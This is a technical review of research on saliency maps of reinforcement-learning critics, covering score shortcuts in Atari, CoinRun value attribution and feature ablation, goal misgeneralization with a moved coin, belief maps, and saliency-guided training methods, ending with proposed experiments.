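Networks do sometimes use the score as a shortcut. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines networks that learned to output the reward at each step of an Atari game. In Seaquest, the score display was the most consistently salient region, and the network's output became much noisier when the researchers removed it. The network didn't need to read the digits, since any change in the score's pixels meant a reward. In Breakout, the ball was most salient, and removing the score had no effect.

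These networks output the current reward rather than a forecast, so the score indicated the correct output more directly than it would for a critic. But the experiment removed the score and checked whether the output changed, which the Ms Pacman comparison did not do.

Features other than the score also correlate with return. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewarded an agent for moving right in the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent's saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer, along with clouds and background textures. The timer correlates with progress because the game is deterministic, and the background moves backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

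Saliency on a score may also fade during training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that saliency in custom Pong games started on the displayed scores, then moved to the ball, the opponent's paddle, and finally the agent's own paddle. Those measurements come from a layer that the actor and critic share, so the critic may have kept using the score after the actor stopped.

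### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs right, past enemies and buzzsaws, to a coin at the end of the level. The game generates levels at random. The coin is the only reward, so V is the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time. Hilton and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the game for about two billion steps, until it failed about one level in 200, and then studied what its value estimate depended on.

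Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of the pixels. Their baseline sets every activation in that layer to zero. The value estimate at this baseline was about as large as a typical one, which makes the baseline less arbitrary than a black screen. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features, such as "coin" and "buzzsaw". They also kept the sign of each attribution, which the Atari maps of Wang and Greydanus don't show, and describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news.

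The attributions usually had sensible signs, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But in one frame, a buzzsaw feature had positive attribution in one place and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect this comes from the same ambiguity as in the pellet example. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall's negative attribution would not mean that the critic predicts trouble there.

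The attribution was also concentrated in very few places. Hilton and colleagues think this may be because the network recognises objects from small patterns of pixels, which can lead it to mistake one thing for another. They looked for errors at steps where events turned out much better or worse than expected from V. V once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the agent's grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

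These errors partly support the view that critic maps look ahead. V rose for something that looked like a coin and fell for something that looked like a hazard, even though the agent had received no reward and hit nothing. The errors also show that V was responding to how the current frame looked, since no coin or extra buzzsaw was there. The attributions are less dependable at such moments. In the buzzsaw frame, most features had both large positive and large negative contributions, which Hilton and colleagues could not explain.

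By contrast, when an agent was trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, apparently because it had memorised how many steps remained, as in the Ninja example. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent finished more than 99.9% of its training levels but only 62% to 64% of levels drawn from the whole game. On familiar levels its critic may have forecast the return very well, even though the objects it relied on did not affect that return. An accurate forecast is therefore not evidence that the map marks the causes of later reward.

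### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues also tested their features by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the hidden layer that corresponds to a feature, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They built this step into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

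| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The effects were large and specific, which is strong evidence that the features' labels are accurate. However, the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as invisibility did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

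This experiment tests the actor more than the critic. Hilton and colleagues found the features through value attribution, but they edited a layer that the actor and critic share and then counted collisions, which depend on the actor's choices. The result shows that a map of V can help researchers find a feature that affects behaviour. Recording V near buzzsaws before and after the edit would show how much the critic also depends on that feature.

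### When the coin is somewhere else

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so a critic that values the coin and one that values the end of the level give the same forecasts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two goals by moving the coin to a random place after training. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

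Varying the coin's position during training reduces the problem. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that an agent trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's value estimate, V, over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. V was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic's training reward had come only from coins, but its estimate depended on other signs that the level was nearly over.

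Saliency maps showed only part of this. Gradient maps of V marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes marked the coin, enemies and buzzsaws as well. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise V), so Langosco and colleagues used only their sizes. They concluded that the coin might still matter somewhat, judging by the maps alone. Comparing V with and without the coin was far more informative.

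The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although V was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being next to the wall. Someone who took a map of V as a picture of the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. This is a serious problem for the more ambitious version of Greydanus and colleagues' view, that the critic's map helps explain what an agent is trying to do.

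The same team also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored the moved coin too. On ordinary levels the coin had received positive value attribution, but on the altered levels it mostly did not. Hilton welcomed the experiments but raised several points about the method:

- The altered levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the small squares that display the agent's velocity. The network therefore had to cope with more than a moved coin.
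- The team used the altered levels both to choose the most important features and to compute the attributions. The coin feature might still have contributed to V, but too weakly to make the list.
- Weaker attribution could mean that the feature responded less to coins in unfamiliar places, or that V depended less on the feature.

Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then computing their attributions on the altered ones. The criticisms don't affect the comparison of 950 images, which used the team's own agents and no attribution.

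### What a map of V leaves out

Even if a critic depends on the right objects, a map of V shows only how the estimate responds to pixels on the current screen, not which events the estimate is based on. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove a closely related result with a small example. An agent first goes up or down, and on either path its next move can earn 2 points or 1, so the best return is 2 either way. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which path the agent expects to take. In general, when a task has more than one optimal policy, it is impossible to recover the expected future from the values afterwards.

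The theorem doesn't rule out finding predictions inside a critic by other means, because it is about values, and a network's hidden layers may contain more information than its output. A map of V, however, measures changes in a single total.

To keep the missing information, Yau and colleagues train a "belief map", $H$, alongside the Q-values. For each action the agent might take now, $H$ gives the expected number of later visits to every combination of state and action, with distant visits discounted. If $R_j$ is the reward for combination $j$, then

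$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j H_j(s,a)\,R_j$$

If $H$ is a differentiable function of the screen, it follows that the gradient for pixel $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map therefore combines many changes in the expected future into one number per pixel. Suppose a ghost in a maze lowers the Q-value by 2. The drop could come from an expected loss of two pellets worth 1 point each or one piece of fruit worth 2, and the map would look the same either way. If the ghost lowers the expected number of pellets by two but raises the expected number of pieces of fruit by one, the changes cancel and the ghost isn't salient.

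The belief map learns by almost the same rule as the Q-values, except that each step adds a 1 for the current state and action instead of the reward just received. If the agent stores both in tables that start at zero, the first equation above holds throughout training. Deep networks start from random weights, so the equation isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

Belief maps can show why an agent misjudges an action. One blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past experience, stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. In a simulated taxi task, the maps for the two best actions showed two different but equally good routes, which the Q-values alone could not show.

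Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when the state is simple enough to list or draw, which excludes most games played from pixels. Towers and colleagues use a network that predicts the reward for each of the next 40 steps, which is easier to apply to such games. Its predictions show when the agent expects reward but not which events will produce it.

### Critic gradients as a training tool

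Some researchers use critic maps to improve agents rather than to explain them. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the pixels with the highest attribution to the Q-value. If $M$ is the resulting mask, training adds the penalty

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

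The method penalises the critic if its estimate changes when the pixels outside the saliency mask disappear. The agent also learns to predict the mask from a distorted version of the image. On a benchmark of simulated control tasks with visual disturbances, the method generalised better than earlier ones.

Bertoin and colleagues note that their method assumes the first saliency maps are reasonably good. If an early map highlighted a score display instead of the objects that produce reward, the penalty would strengthen the critic's dependence on the score.

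*DeGuV* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, learns a mask by minimising the Bellman residual, which is the mismatch between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It argues that distractions don't change the optimal Q-value, so reducing the error should also remove the distractions. That works for pixels unrelated to return, but in Ninja the background colour helped the critic predict the return on its training levels, so minimising this error would favour a mask that keeps the background.

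*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents without rewards and then gives them new tasks. Its network predicts discounted totals of future features, much like a belief map, and combines them into a Q-value. The network keeps the pixels with the largest Q-value gradients and learns to use them to predict what happens next and which action the agent took.

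Sun and colleagues varied the weight given to these masked images in training. Across four tasks with a simulated walker, the average return was 341 with no weight, 439 with the best weight, and 396 with double the best weight. They attribute the drop to too much focus on salient regions. The benefit also varied between robots. Removing the saliency-guided part of the method lowered the average return from 485 to 352 for a four-legged robot, but only from 602 to 600 for a simulated cheetah.

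These results show that critic gradients can pick out pixels useful for control, but not that the gradients look ahead, because a robot's body matters for both its next movement and its later reward. The simulated control tasks also have no score display, so they can't test whether a critic relies on one. Training the same agents with masks from the actor's gradients would show whether the critic's gradients add anything the actor's don't.

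### Tests that would separate the readings

The simplest test is to change the displayed score and record V. In Ms Pacman, a researcher could copy the score from a later frame into an earlier one without changing the pellets, and then remove pellets without changing the score. Copying a real score is better than blanking it out, because a blank score never occurs in play. If V changes with the score but not with the pellets, the critic is using the score as a measure of progress.

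Atrey and colleagues altered the score in Amidar, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* did the same in Breakout, but neither study reports how V changed. Another useful test would be to train a new critic on frames without the score. If its forecasts were just as accurate, critics would not need the score, even if they use it when it is visible.

Another test would vary the discount factor. Several critics would learn from the same recorded games, with the actor unchanged, so that only the forecasting task differs. A hazard 60 steps away has a weight of 0.002 with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.55 with 0.99 and 0.94 with 0.999. If critic maps look ahead, distant objects should become more salient as the discount factor rises. The score might also become more salient, because it can be a clue to distant reward. The test would therefore work best with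 the score hidden.

The most direct test would move a future hazard without changing the best action. In CoinRun, this could mean choosing a stretch where the agent has to keep running right whatever lies beyond, then adding a buzzsaw at various distances past it, still on screen. Mott and colleagues did something similar in Seaquest when they pasted a fish into frames at an unexpected time and place. The agent moved towards the fish and fired at it, but the researchers report only its actions and attention, not V.

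The actor doesn't need to respond to the distant buzzsaw yet, but an accurate critic should lower V by as much as the buzzsaw lowers the agent's chance of finishing. If that chance falls from 99% to 96%, V should fall by about 0.03, counting the coin as a reward of 1 and ignoring the small discount for time. Playing on from each version 1,000 times would measure the drop in the chance of finishing with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A critic that tracks only the end wall or the time remaining would hardly react to the buzzsaw. Saliency maps of the same frames would show whether the buzzsaw is bright in the critic's map and dark in the actor's.
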